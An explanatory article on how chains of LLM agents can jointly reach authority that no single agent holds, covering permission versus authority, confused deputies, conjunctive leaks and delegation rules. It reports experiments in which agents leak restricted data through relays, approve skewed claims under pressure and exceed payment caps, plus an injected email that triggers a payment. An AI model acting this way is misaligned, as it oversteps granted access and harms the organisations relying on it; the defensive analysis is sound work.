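# Composite reachable authority in multi-agent systems: how delegation chains can grant broader capability than any single agent

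## What is the difference between what an agent may do and what it can bring about?

An AI agent is a program, today usually driven by a large language model, that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can operate, such as a database query, a web browser or a company's mail service. The model receives a description of each tool and writes a structured request to use one. The surrounding software runs the request and returns the result, which the model can use to choose its next step. In a multi-agent system, an agent can also call other agents, and some agents can start new ones.

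An administrator can give each agent a short list of allowed operations, check every list carefully, and still not know what the agents can do together. Computer security researchers were working on versions of this problem by the 1970s, and their distinctions apply to language-model agents with little change.

### Principals, boundaries and delegation

In access control, a principal is a person or program to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. A permission is a direct right to perform an operation on a resource, such as reading a particular calendar. An agent's boundary is the set of permissions someone has assigned it.

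*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) sorts the principals in an agent system into five layers. From top to bottom, these are the human user, the organisation that deploys the system, an orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints that carry out the operations. A user may ask for something that the organisation prohibits, and an organisation may install a tool that a given user has no right to use. Sub-agents may have their own credentials and separate memories, which creates more points where authority can diverge from what the user meant to delegate.

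Delegation means handing another agent a task, with or without the permissions to carry it out. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats it as a contractual relation between a human and an agent, in which the agent may pass parts of what it received to another agent. The relation can carry conditions. For example, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the corporate network. *Bounded Agents* (2026) traces the usual route from user to orchestrator to sub-agent to tool. The delegation chain is the ordered list of principals along such a route, from the original requester to the agent that acts. Surapani and colleagues note that delegation can also branch, merge and run between peers, so real systems are often more complex than a single chain.

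An agent that delegates a task without passing on any permissions may still gain the use of whatever permissions the receiving agent already holds. This gain does not appear in a list of permissions.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do to the things it can access directly, while authority also covers any effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, a user named Alice has permission to read the file /etc/passwd, where Unix systems keep their list of accounts, and another user, Bob, does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can read the file's contents without anyone breaking a rule of the system. Bob therefore has authority to read the file, even though he lacks permission.

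Bob's authority in this case comes both from the permissions, which let Alice read the file and talk to Bob, and from Alice's behaviour, because she passes the text on. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives the same example for writing, where Alice puts any text Bob requests into the file, so Bob has authority to change a file that he cannot open.

A more familiar case comes from *Permity*, a mailing-list thread started by Nicol (2026), in which Alan Karp described a web server and the file that holds its home page. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file, but any visitor who requests the page causes the server to read the file and display it. Someone who looked only at permissions might therefore wrongly conclude that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a person's authority changes when the program they call changes its behaviour, even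 if their permissions stay the same. This is a problem when the program is a language model, because nobody can tell from its code how it will respond to a given request.

The gap can open even when nobody is careless or malicious, as an example from Miller shows. Suppose Alice wants Bob to use a resource, Carol, but wants to be able to withdraw the access later. She writes a small program that forwards Bob's requests to Carol and that she can switch off, and she gives Bob access only to this forwarder. This is sound practice. Now a security officer asks for a list of everyone with permission to access Carol, a report that earlier researchers had proposed as a safeguard. The list omits Bob, whose only permission is for the forwarder, so it misleads the officer about who can use Carol.

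The distinction also makes the principle of least privilege ambiguous. Under this principle, a program should have no more privilege than its job requires, which Miller and Shapiro observe could mean least permission or least authority. An agent whose only permission is to call a very powerful agent would have minimal permission but far more authority than its job requires.

Researchers disagree about whether permission can exceed authority. In Nicol's thread, Miller wrote that it never does. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, gives a small program as a counterexample. One object holds a reference to another, but its only method has an empty body, so it never changes anything. Miller and Koepe seem to differ over what counts as an effect. Koepe's formal definition counts changes to an object's state that some method call would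 produce, while for Miller the right to invoke an object is already a power to affect it. Miller's broader sense suits agents better, and it has to include reading, because an agent can copy a customer database without changing it.

### Four bounds on authority

Because authority depends on how programs behave, nobody can in general calculate it exactly. What an analyst can do is calculate a bound, a set that is sure to contain everything the program can really bring about. Miller described several such bounds informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), in *Permission and Authority Revisited*, then defined permission and authority within a small model of an object-oriented language and separated four bounds. Koepe restates the definitions, with the name "maximal" for what appears to be the topological bound. In plain words:

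- The current bound covers what an object can access or affect in the program's present state.
- The eventual bound covers what it can access or affect in any state that the actual program can get to.
- The behavioural bound covers any state consistent with a description of how the program behaves, such as a written policy.
- The topological bound covers any state that the existing connections allow, whatever the objects on those connections choose to do.

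The formal versions all have the same shape. Write CA(σ, o) for the current authority of object o in state σ. To get the eventual authority, take every state σ′ that the program can reach from σ, find CA(σ′, o) in each, and form the union of the results. The behavioural and topological versions repeat this over larger collections of states. If the program really does conform to its description, the four sets nest:

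current ⊆ eventual ⊆ behavioural ⊆ topological

Each union in these definitions is restricted to objects that already exist in the starting state σ. This matters for agents that create other agents, because an object created later can help bring about an effect, but effects on that new object are not counted.

Because the sets are nested, an access missing from the topological set must also be missing from the eventual set, but an access in the topological set may not be in the eventual one. Miller rates topological authority as easy to calculate and safe to rely on, eventual authority as safe but intractable, and every bound on permissions alone as unsafe, because none of them reveals indirect access. The topological bound can include accesses that will never happen, because it treats every program as potentially hostile. In the case of Alice's forwarder, it would include the possibility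 that the forwarder gives Bob direct access to Carol, which Alice built it to prevent. A behavioural bound avoids that mistake, but only if somebody has good grounds for trusting the description of the forwarder. Such grounds are easier to find for ten lines of ordinary code than for a language model. All of these bounds also leave out covert channels, which are ways of passing information that the system's designers never intended as communication.

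### Access lists and capability tokens

How far authority spreads depends partly on how a system records permissions. The textbook model is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the allowed operations in each cell. An access list stores one column of the table alongside its resource. When a request arrives, the system looks for the requester's name on the list. A capability system stores the rows instead, so each program holds its own capability tokens, which are unforgeable credentials that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which concerns high-risk actions by AI systems, similarly describes such tokens as designating both an object and the operations permitted on it.

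*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, though many people thought they were because both seem to store the same table of access rights. With an access list, a program refers to a resource by a name, such as a file name, which confers no rights. The program's rights come from the identity under which it is running. With a capability, the reference itself includes the right to use the resource.

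They call the access-list situation ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone it recognises as entitled to pass. When a Unix program tries to open a file, for example, it presents no credential with its request, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under.

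Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives cp two file names. To open the files, cp must be able to read and write anything the user might have named, so it needs all of the user's authority over the file system. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the command shell opens the two files itself and passes cat two open connections, which are all cat needs to make the copy. In practice cat also runs with the user's full authority, but the copy would still succeed without the rest of it.

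Like cp, an agent that receives a request in words gets a name or a description and acts on it with its own standing permissions. It can therefore become a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions to do something its requester had no right to do. Access lists also fit poorly with agents that come and go. Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual running programs as separate entries. The lists named user accounts, because someone has to keep them current and accounts change slowly. If an orchestrator starts a dozen sub-agents for one task, listing each separately takes a lot of work, while running them all under one account gives them all the same rights.

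Capability tokens have begun to appear in designs for language-model agents. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), an agent that holds a token may delegate a bounded part of its authority to another agent, and it signs the handover. The new token can only narrow the authority of the old one. This narrowing is called attenuation.

Tokens still leave a gap between permission and authority. A token that lets one agent call another is itself a permission, and whatever the second agent does in response is part of the first agent's authority. Stricter capability designs do make the possible routes easier to trace. In what Miller and colleagues call the object-capability model, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if she already has access to both of them, so two unconnected groups of programs can never become connected. Looser designs treat tokens like physical keys that a holder can copy for anyone, so an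 analyst cannot rule out a transfer just because the two parties have no link inside the system.

### Composite reachable authority

An agent's composite reachable authority is the set of all outcomes it can bring about through itself and every agent it can call or create. "Reachable" refers to the paths of calls and creations that lead out from the starting agent. "Composite" means that the set includes outcomes that need several permissions together, called conjunctive outcomes. For example, if one agent can read a document and another can publish web pages, publishing that document is a conjunctive outcome. An outcome belongs to the set even if no agent ever attempts it.

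"Composite reachable authority" is not an established term but a description built from the older vocabulary. Recent work on agents uses several related terms. The closest work in substance is *AuthorityLens* (2026), which determines which of 599 fixed outcomes an agent system can realise and the minimum number of principals each requires. In the mode that asks for approval, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could realise 597 of them. Of these, 318 required only one principal and 279 required two.

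*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "composite principal" for an ordered sequence of identities, each stored with the capabilities it held when it delegated, the time of the delegation and how long the delegation lasts. Despite the similar name, this differs from composite reachable authority because it records how authority was passed along for one proposed action, not which outcomes were available.

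*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for a sequence of actions that violates a policy as a whole even though each step passes its own check. Such a failure requires a policy to violate, whereas an agent has a composite reachable authority whether or not anyone has written down what it should not do.

Security companies use their own terms for related ideas. Pillar Security's *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph* calls for a map of the tools an agent can invoke, the data it can query, the agents it can call and the outside systems it can affect. Its example is an invoice-processing agent that has access to a personnel database through a shared tool server, a connection nobody had mapped when the agent was built. Pomerium's *agent blast radius* emphasizes the maximum scope of action an agent can achieve by combining tools and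 using delegated authority. This is very close to the definition above. A map of connections still differs from a set of outcomes, because it can show that an agent has a path to the database and a path to a mail server without showing whether data can travel from one to the other.

### An example: Ana and her three agents

Ana's company allows her to read her own calendar and its customer records, but not to send mail to outside addresses. She gives her tasks to an agent called Planner, which can call two other agents, Records and Mail.

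| Principal | Permissions | Agents it can call |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Read her calendar; read customer records | Planner |
| Planner | Read Ana's calendar | Records, Mail |
| Records | Read customer records | None |
| Mail | Send mail outside the company | None |

The outcome to watch is customer data leaving the company, which happens when any content from a customer record reaches an outside address.

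## How can several bounded agents reach what none of them can reach alone?

Ana's three agents can get customer data out of the company, even though none of them has permission to both read the data and send it. Groups of agents can exceed their members' individual limits in several ways, and a check that catches one can miss another. We assume for now that each agent acts with its own permissions, no matter who asked for the work.

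### Borrowing another agent's permission

Planner has no permission to send mail, but it can call Mail, which sends the messages Planner requests. Planner's authority therefore includes sending mail outside the company. So does Ana's, because she can call Planner, even though the company does not let her write to outside addresses herself.

When Mail serves her, it becomes a confused deputy. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, considers language models especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. It also describes a variant in which an agent that lacks permission for an action configures and starts a new agent to take it.

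*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) measured borrowed access in simulated company workflows. A relay agent passed a requester's question to a specialist agent with wider access and brought back the answer. Ten language models were tested in nine runs each, and in 70 of the 90 runs restricted information reached a requester who had no right to it. The rate varied from 11% to 100% between models. The specialist had a channel for checking what the requester was allowed to see but never used it to ask. The relay added almost no protection, forwarding 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures.

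In the personnel scenario, the agents never disclosed pay to the requester, but they disclosed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. They seem to have judged how sensitive each item was without checking who was asking. The researchers changed the workflow to pass the requester's permissions along with the request. In 20 new runs, all using one model, the agents still answered every time and disclosed no restricted information.

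### Combining permissions that no agent holds together

Now Planner asks Records for a customer's details, copies the reply into a message and asks Mail to send it. Records only reads a record, Mail only sends a message, and Planner only makes two calls it is allowed to make, yet customer data leaves the company. This outcome is conjunctive because it needs both permissions, which Planner borrows from different agents, and it needs Planner to carry the text between them.

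*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls such a sequence "semantic privilege escalation" when its combined effect exceeds what anyone meant to authorise. Access control that checks each call separately does not detect it.

An ordinary request can cause this. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 146 test tasks in which a user's request legitimately needs both internal configuration and an outside service. In one, the user asks an agent to read a project's environment file, summarise the configuration in a Google Doc and email the link to the operations team. The file contains credentials, which end up in both the document and the email.

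Ten other tasks in the same work divide the steps between two agents. One agent reviews the full configuration and writes the result to shared storage. Another agent, started later in the same workspace, reads the credentials from that storage. The agents don't need to call each other, so a map of only which agents can call which others would not show this route.

### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

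Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, states the problem as a theorem. His model has rules of the form S → T, meaning that anyone who has everything in S can obtain everything in T. The closure of a starting set A, written cl(A), is the set that results from applying the rules to A until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F, a set of forbidden outcomes.

The theorem is that two sets A and B can each be safe while their union A ∪ B is unsafe.

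Three elements are enough to prove that several agents can together reach what none of them can reach alone. In Ana's company, let u₁ stand for reading customer records, u₂ for sending mail outside the company, and f for customer data leaving the company. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}, and f is the only forbidden outcome.

| Starting set | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| {u₁} | {u₁} | Yes |
| {u₂} | {u₂} | Yes |
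| {u₁, u₂} | {u₁, u₂, f} | No |

Records has u₁ and Mail has u₂, so each passes a check on its own, but the pair fails. Spera pools the capabilities of everyone in a group, which assumes that the members can pass material to one another. Planner provides that link here. If nothing could carry text from Records to Mail, the data would stay inside, and the rule would need a channel between them as a third input.

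The proof depends on the "and" in the rule. Suppose that every rule had just one input. Anyone who found an outcome in the closure of A ∪ B could then trace it back one step at a time, with a single predecessor at each step, until the trail ended at one starting element. That element belongs to A or to B, so one of the two sets reaches the outcome without help from the other:

cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B)

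If neither closure on the right contains a forbidden outcome, the closure on the left cannot contain one either. Spera states this equality only for sets whose closures do not overlap, but the argument works without that condition. One-input rules can represent borrowing, because being able to call Mail is enough to send mail. An analyst can therefore find borrowing by following arrows on a map of calls. To find the leak of customer data, the analyst also needs a rule that applies only when both inputs are present.

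A stricter rule for individual agents can protect the group, so Spera's claim that better component design cannot repair the failure is too strong. The theorem shows that it is not enough to approve each agent because its own closure contains nothing forbidden. But if the company let no agent send outside mail, u₂ would be absent from every agent's set and therefore from every union. The company would also lose the use of outside mail, which is why administrators usually prefer to look at combinations. Reid and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion about behaviour. They recommend testing the whole system as it will run, because agents that pass their individual evaluations can still fail together.

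One objection is that security researchers have known this for decades. Campbell's *Agentic Shadow Infrastructure* (2026) points to the long-standing search for "toxic combinations" of permissions, and to tools such as BloodHound, which trace paths that an attacker could follow through a network of accounts and resources. Spera concedes the point and notes that the same effect was familiar in logic programming and in Petri nets, a way of modelling concurrent processes. He replies that he gives it a precise form for AI agents, with a smallest possible counterexample, a description of the boundary between safe and unsafe sets, and methods for computing what a group can reach. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it means the central result is much less new than the abstract suggests. Most of the practical value must come from the computing methods.

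### How common are joint dependencies?

Spera also looked for "and" rules in 900 trajectories (records of the steps in tasks that use several tools) from two public benchmarks, ToolBench and TaskBench. He counted a trajectory as conjunctive if some capability in it needed several others jointly and no chain of one-input rules could produce it. By this definition, 383 trajectories, or 42.6%, were conjunctive (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

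The TaskBench benchmark comes with graphs that show which tools depend on which, and Spera used these as the correct answers. For ToolBench, the other benchmark, a program inferred the dependencies. Two people also labelled a 10% sample by hand, and their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.81. This is substantial agreement between the two people, but it does not show how often the program was right about the other 90%. Spera acknowledges that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few dependencies. The confidence interval does not cover this kind of error. He plans to repeat the study on two more datasets.

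The study measured whether tasks were conjunctive, not whether agents breached permissions. A conjunctive task can be unobjectionable, such as a travel booking that requires both a flight search and a hotel search to compare prices. Spera did not assign the tools to agents with different permissions or mark any outcomes as forbidden. His result makes it plausible that a map with only one-input rules would misdescribe many real tasks, but it does not estimate how many agent systems can reach something they should not.

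### Inferring what no single source contains

A conjunctive outcome can also be a piece of knowledge. Suppose Ana's calendar shows a confidential meeting at a street address, and the organiser left out the customer's name because Ana is not cleared to know it. Planner reads the entry and asks Records which customer has an office at that address. Both lookups are permitted, and together they give Ana the name.

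This has the same "and" structure as the leak by mail, but it is harder to foresee. An administrator who grants the right to send mail knows what mail does, but cannot tell from a list of permissions that an address in one place identifies a customer in another. A capable model may find connections the administrator missed.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested this in 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive conclusion and some with a harmless one. Each scenario divided the necessary facts among several agents so that none could reach the conclusion alone. In the paper's main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has a record of what each customer bought, and a third holds insurance claims. A questioner who combines the answers learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one.

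When the answering agents only reasoned step by step before replying, the questioner succeeded in more than 60% of the sensitive cases. The questioner was given a correct plan of whom to ask and what to ask for, which a real attacker would have to discover, so this figure approximates an upper bound on leakage.

Inference is difficult to block because a harmless combination of records can look much like a harmful one to an agent that sees only its own part. In the defences tested, agents that tried to work out what the questioner was after refused 89–97% of the sensitive queries, but success on the harmless tasks fell from 64–76% to 53–62%. Letting the agents share their histories of questions, and letting any one of them veto an answer, kept success on the harmless tasks at 66–70% while still blocking 86–90% of the sensitive queries.

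*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that even when each agent is limited in how much it can reveal about its secret, a chain of agents can leak much more than these individual limits suggest, because later agents reuse and transform what earlier ones produced. Each limit has the form I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ, where the mutual information I measures how much an agent's output Oᵢ reveals about its secret Sᵢ, and εᵢ is the most that the designer will accept.

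A standard example from cryptography shows that two outputs can together reveal a secret even when neither reveals anything about it alone. Let s be a secret bit and r a random bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1. One agent publishes r. Another publishes s ⊕ r, which is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Each output alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of s, so it reveals nothing about s. Anyone who sees both can recover s exactly.

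### One requester on both sides of an approval

Organisations often divide a sensitive task so that the person who prepares an action cannot also approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) traces this practice from accounting to modern security standards, including the US catalogue NIST SP 800-53. Some guidance now applies it to agents. Microsoft, for example, cites financial services in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

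Suppose Ana's company adds an agent called Reviewer, and Mail now refuses to send customer data unless Reviewer has approved the message. A single request from Ana can still produce both the draft and the approval if Planner can call Reviewer and Reviewer relies on Planner's account of why the message is necessary. The log shows that two agents took part, although all the information behind the decision came from the requesting side. According to an industry analysis that Jing quotes, people cannot approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other."

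The remaining protection depends on what Reviewer bases its decision on. If it consults a list of approved recipients that Planner cannot change, Planner cannot get an unlisted recipient approved by giving a misleading account. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents that has some restrictions of this kind. An agent can give permissions to agents it has created but never to itself, and the system reserves certain approvals for humans. In one optional arrangement, the agent that builds a program cannot run it and the agent that runs it cannot alter it, so neither can do both jobs alone. An orchestrator that directs both agents could still try to have them build and run a harmful program, so the approvals reserved for humans provide a stronger separation.

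There is little direct evidence about how often agents lose this separation in practice. Ma and colleagues list agents approving each other's requests as a risk but did not test it, and Jing's experiments exclude collusion between agents. Ma and colleagues did test whether a requester can sway a reviewer, using a simulation in which someone falsely blamed an outside supplier for an incident with an internal cause. The reviewing agent endorsed the false claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, and in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The reviewer also opened fewer evidence records in the vice-president's case. A follow-up suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but its 48 runs were too few to settle the question (p = 0.07).

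### Approvals that add up over time

An administrator may never see the dangerous combination as a single request. For example, in January one administrator might let Records read customer records for a sales report. In March a colleague might let Mail write to outside addresses for a newsletter. In June a third administrator might let Planner call both agents so that it can arrange Ana's meetings. Each decision is sensible on its own, but the last one opens a route for customer data to leave the company.

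In a more elaborate example from Campbell, an agent receives permission to create temporary data stores, then to read a second data source, then to hand work to a child agent. Reviewers approve each change. The agent can now copy the sensitive source into a store that outlives its approved period and give the child a credential for it. The company's inventory lists neither the copy nor the credential.

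In Campbell's notation, the approved setup at time t is B(t), which consists of the original setup B(0) and the approved changes c₁ to cₙ. P(t) is what company policy allows at that time. The problem arises when

grant(cᵢ; ctxᵢ) ⊆ P(tᵢ) for every i, but reach(B(t)) ⊄ P(t)

Here grant(cᵢ; ctxᵢ) is what a change was supposed to permit in the context where someone approved it, and reach(B(t)) is everything the whole setup could make possible. Read literally, the condition also covers a case in which nothing combined and the company only tightened its policy after the approvals. Campbell's alternative version avoids this by requiring all the grants, taken together, to fit the current policy. He also separates potential reach from what existing controls let the agent do. If a filter reliably removed customer data from outgoing mail, Ana's company would have only a potential problem.

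Campbell considers this different from the older search for toxic combinations, which examines a set of permissions at one moment. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because an analyst who examined the permissions on the day the June grant took effect would find the complete dangerous set. Campbell usefully adds the question of which approval made the combination dangerous, and so when somebody needs to look again. His paper offers a model with worked scenarios but no experiment.

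Other studies suggest that individual approvals are a weak safeguard. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. An approval may also last longer than the user expects. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that some retain approvals across tasks and sessions, so later actions go ahead without a new prompt.

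Actions can accumulate as well as permissions. Ma and colleagues simulated a company in which five customer-service agents could each pay compensation up to a local limit, while a shared cap applied to each customer's quarterly total. The agents exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs. They could look up earlier payments, but under stronger pressure to perform they did so less often and paid out more. A list of permitted operations would not reveal this problem, because every payment is the same kind of operation and only the total exceeds the cap.

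### Authorisation across a whole workflow

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, argues that these problems would remain even if no attacker could plant instructions in what an agent reads. Tallam represents a workflow as a graph in which each point is an agent's action and each arrow is a flow of data, and divides what must hold across the entire graph into three parts: transitive delegation, aggregation inference and temporal validity.

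Transitive delegation concerns how much authority each agent should have after a request has passed through several others. Under Tallam's conditions, authority must not grow along the chain, and every later access must require the original requester's own authorisation, though that alone is not enough. These conditions rule out the kind of borrowing in Ana's company. Ana may not send outside mail, so Mail would have to refuse to send it when the request began with her.

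Aggregation inference generalizes the problem of the unnamed customer. The question is whether, given permitted access to sources d₁ to dⱼ, the requester may see a result r = f(d₁, …, dⱼ). Statisticians and intelligence agencies faced this question long before AI agents. Agents make it harder because f is now a neural network that nobody has formally specified, and because an agent may discover new sources as it works. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

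Temporal validity concerns permissions that change while the work is under way. Suppose Planner obtains a customer record for Ana at 11:55, the company withdraws her access at noon, and Planner delivers its summary at 12:05. Checks at the start of the workflow and at each retrieval would miss the change, because Ana had access until noon. A check before delivery would catch it, but the work of preparing the summary would be wasted.

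Tallam's example of a company takeover shows that limiting an agent's access can also distort a result. An analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that might affect the price. The retrieval agent can read the main collection of documents but not a restricted memo about a possible further liability. Even if every agent stays within its access limits, the analyst may receive a summary that looks complete but omits the most important item.

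Tallam also reports three faults in a commercial AI platform, none involving an attacker. When the software failed to tie a user's session to one workspace, it fell back to a login that covered the whole platform. A separate function reported that a user had entered a restricted workspace although the restriction had not taken effect. The platform also accepted add-on agents without verifying how their software had been built. Engineers fixed all three faults. The cases show that authority can widen through ordinary engineering decisions, but they come from a single platform, and none involved agents combining what they knew.

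## Does an invoked agent act under its own authority or its caller's?

Customer data can leave Ana's company because Mail sends messages with its own permission, no matter who asks. An administrator could instead have Mail check Planner's permissions, or Ana's, and refuse requests they don't allow. The choice of rule determines how much authority an agent gains from being able to call others. Designers of operating systems, databases and programming languages have tried most of the possible rules since the 1970s, and their experience shows the drawbacks of each.

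### Six rules

Suppose a request starts with a user and passes along a chain of agents until one of them tries to use a resource. Write P(x) for the permissions that an administrator has assigned to x. The system could decide what the agent may do in any of these ways:

- Own permissions: the agent uses P(agent), whoever called it.
- Caller's permissions: the agent uses P(caller), the permissions of whoever invoked it directly, in place of its own.
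- User's permissions: the agent uses P(user), the permissions of the person who made the original request, in place of its own.
- Agent–user overlap: the agent uses P(agent) ∩ P(user), so it and the user must both hold a permission.
- Chain overlap: the agent uses only the permissions that everyone on the chain holds, from the user to the agent itself.
- Token only: assigned permissions do not count, and the agent uses only the capability tokens that arrive with the request.

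The table applies each rule to Ana's company. For the token rule, suppose Ana gives Planner one token for her calendar and another for a single customer's record, and Planner passes the second token to Records.

| Rule | Records can use | Mail can use | Planner's total reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own permissions | Customer records | Outside mail | Calendar, customer records, outside mail, customer data leaving the company |
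| Caller's permissions | Calendar | Calendar | Calendar |
| User's permissions | Calendar, customer records | Calendar, customer records | Calendar, customer records |
| Agent–user overlap | Customer records | Nothing | Calendar, customer records |
| Chain overlap | Nothing | Nothing | Calendar |
| Token only | One customer's record | Nothing | Calendar, one customer's record |

The row for caller's permissions assumes that Planner has only its own calendar permission when it calls the other agents. If the same rule applied to Ana's call to Planner, Planner would run with Ana's permissions. A system that passed on whatever permissions were in force would then give Ana's permissions to Records and Mail too, and the result would match the row for user's permissions. A designer who wants an agent to act "as its caller" has to specify whether the agent gets the caller's own permissions or the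 permissions the caller is running with.

The agent–user overlap gives Planner the same total reach as the user's permissions because Ana's agents, taken together, hold every permission she has. In general, the total is

P(user) ∩ (P(agent₁) ∪ … ∪ P(agentₙ))

which can be smaller than P(user) but never larger. The two rules differ more in what each agent can do. With the user's permissions, Records can read Ana's calendar, so an instruction hidden in a customer record might get it to do so. With the overlap, it has no access to the calendar.

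Every rule except own permissions stops the leak by blocking access to outside mail. Two of the rules still let Planner search both the calendar and all the customer records, so Ana can work out the withheld name of the customer she is meeting.

### The confused deputy

The standard example of what goes wrong when an invoked program uses its own permissions comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His "nearly true story" took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about use of the programming language to a SYSX file called STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

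SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Cutting the compiler's permissions would not solve the problem. Removing the licence would protect BILL, but the compiler could no longer record its statistics. Limiting the licence to STAT would let it record them, but a user could then destroy them by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy also considered having the compiler check file names, but rejected this because users have good reasons to send output to other directories, and some may have legitimate access to SYSX. A list of forbidden names would need a new entry whenever someone added a sensitive file.

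Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It ran with both the user's permissions, which it needed to write the debugging output, and its own licence, which it needed to write the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which to use for a given file. Switching to another of the six rules would not have been enough. With the user's permissions alone, every user would need the right to write to STAT. With the agent–user overlap, users would still need that right, and the compiler would need the right to write to every user's files.

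Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This protected BILL, but some applications needed more than two, and it was not obvious how to extend the idea beyond files. Hardy prefers to give the compiler a capability token for STAT and have the user supply another for the debugging file. A user without a token for BILL then cannot direct the compiler to write to it. Hardy had an interest in this conclusion because he worked for Key Logic, which developed a capability-based operating system, but his argument does not depend on that interest.

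With language models, the confusion is harder to remove. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, and that the harmful request arrives as text in a document, an email or a tool's response. In their example, a user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the finance agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling it but has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

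### Lending out an agent's own permissions

Designers often want a program to use its own permissions for other people's requests. *Protection of data file contents* (Ritchie, 1979), a patent filed in July 1973, describes a way to do this in Unix. It adds one bit, known as setuid, to each program file. When the bit is on, anyone who runs the program takes on the identity of the file's owner while it runs. In a message that rob (2023) quoted on a Unix history mailing list, Douglas McIlroy recalled that the idea arose from the leader board for a game called Moo. The leader board file had to be updatable on behalf of any player but protected against false updates.

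Setuid lets the game write to the leader board file without giving players permission to do so. Players gain some authority over the file, but only by playing. Giving a program its own permissions works best in cases like this, where it offers one narrow operation on a resource that its callers should not touch directly.

Databases offer the same choice for stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database. A procedure with definer's rights runs with its owner's privileges, and one with invoker's rights runs with those of whoever calls it. Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* describes how an administrator can let users run certain procedures without giving them direct access to the underlying tables, so that they can reach the data only through those procedures. Oracle's database uses definer's rights by default, whereas PostgreSQL uses invoker's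 rights.

The main objection to giving a program its own permissions is that it has to withstand every request a caller might devise. CYBERTEC (2019) describes one way a PostgreSQL procedure can fail to do so. The procedure refers to functions and tables by name, and the database searches for those names in a list of places. If untrusted users can write to one of those places, an attacker can put a function there with the name the procedure expects. The procedure may then run the attacker's function with the privileges of the procedure's owner. On Unix, a setuid program can switch between identities, much as Tymshare's programs could after the repair. *Setuid Demystified* (Chen, Wagner and Dean) reports that programmers widely misunderstand the system calls that switch identities, which has led to many security flaws.

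An agent that accepts requests in ordinary language is much harder to secure than a game that records scores. Even so, some new designs let a called agent act with its own permissions. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes Touba, a programming language for agents in which a specialist keeps its own declared capabilities when another agent calls it. The caller must have declared that it uses the specialist, and the specialist must accept that caller. In Ana's company, both checks would let Planner call Mail, because the company set up the agents to work that way. Customer data could still get out, because neither check limits what Planner can ask Mail to do.

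When an agent acts under its own permissions, it can also be unclear who is responsible. If Mail sends a message through its own account, the mail server's log shows only Mail, and Ana's part is visible only if another record preserves the delegation chain. Unix partly addresses this by keeping the identity of the person who started a setuid program alongside the identity whose rights the program is using.

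### Acting as the caller or the user

Invoker's rights suit a program that performs a useful task but needs no resources of its own. Suppose a database administrator writes a procedure that deletes old rows from whatever table the caller names. With invoker's rights, callers can use it only on tables they could already change. Oracle recommends invoker's rights for procedures that a highly privileged account owns and less privileged users run. Calling such a program adds nothing to the caller's permissions, so it does not become a confused deputy.

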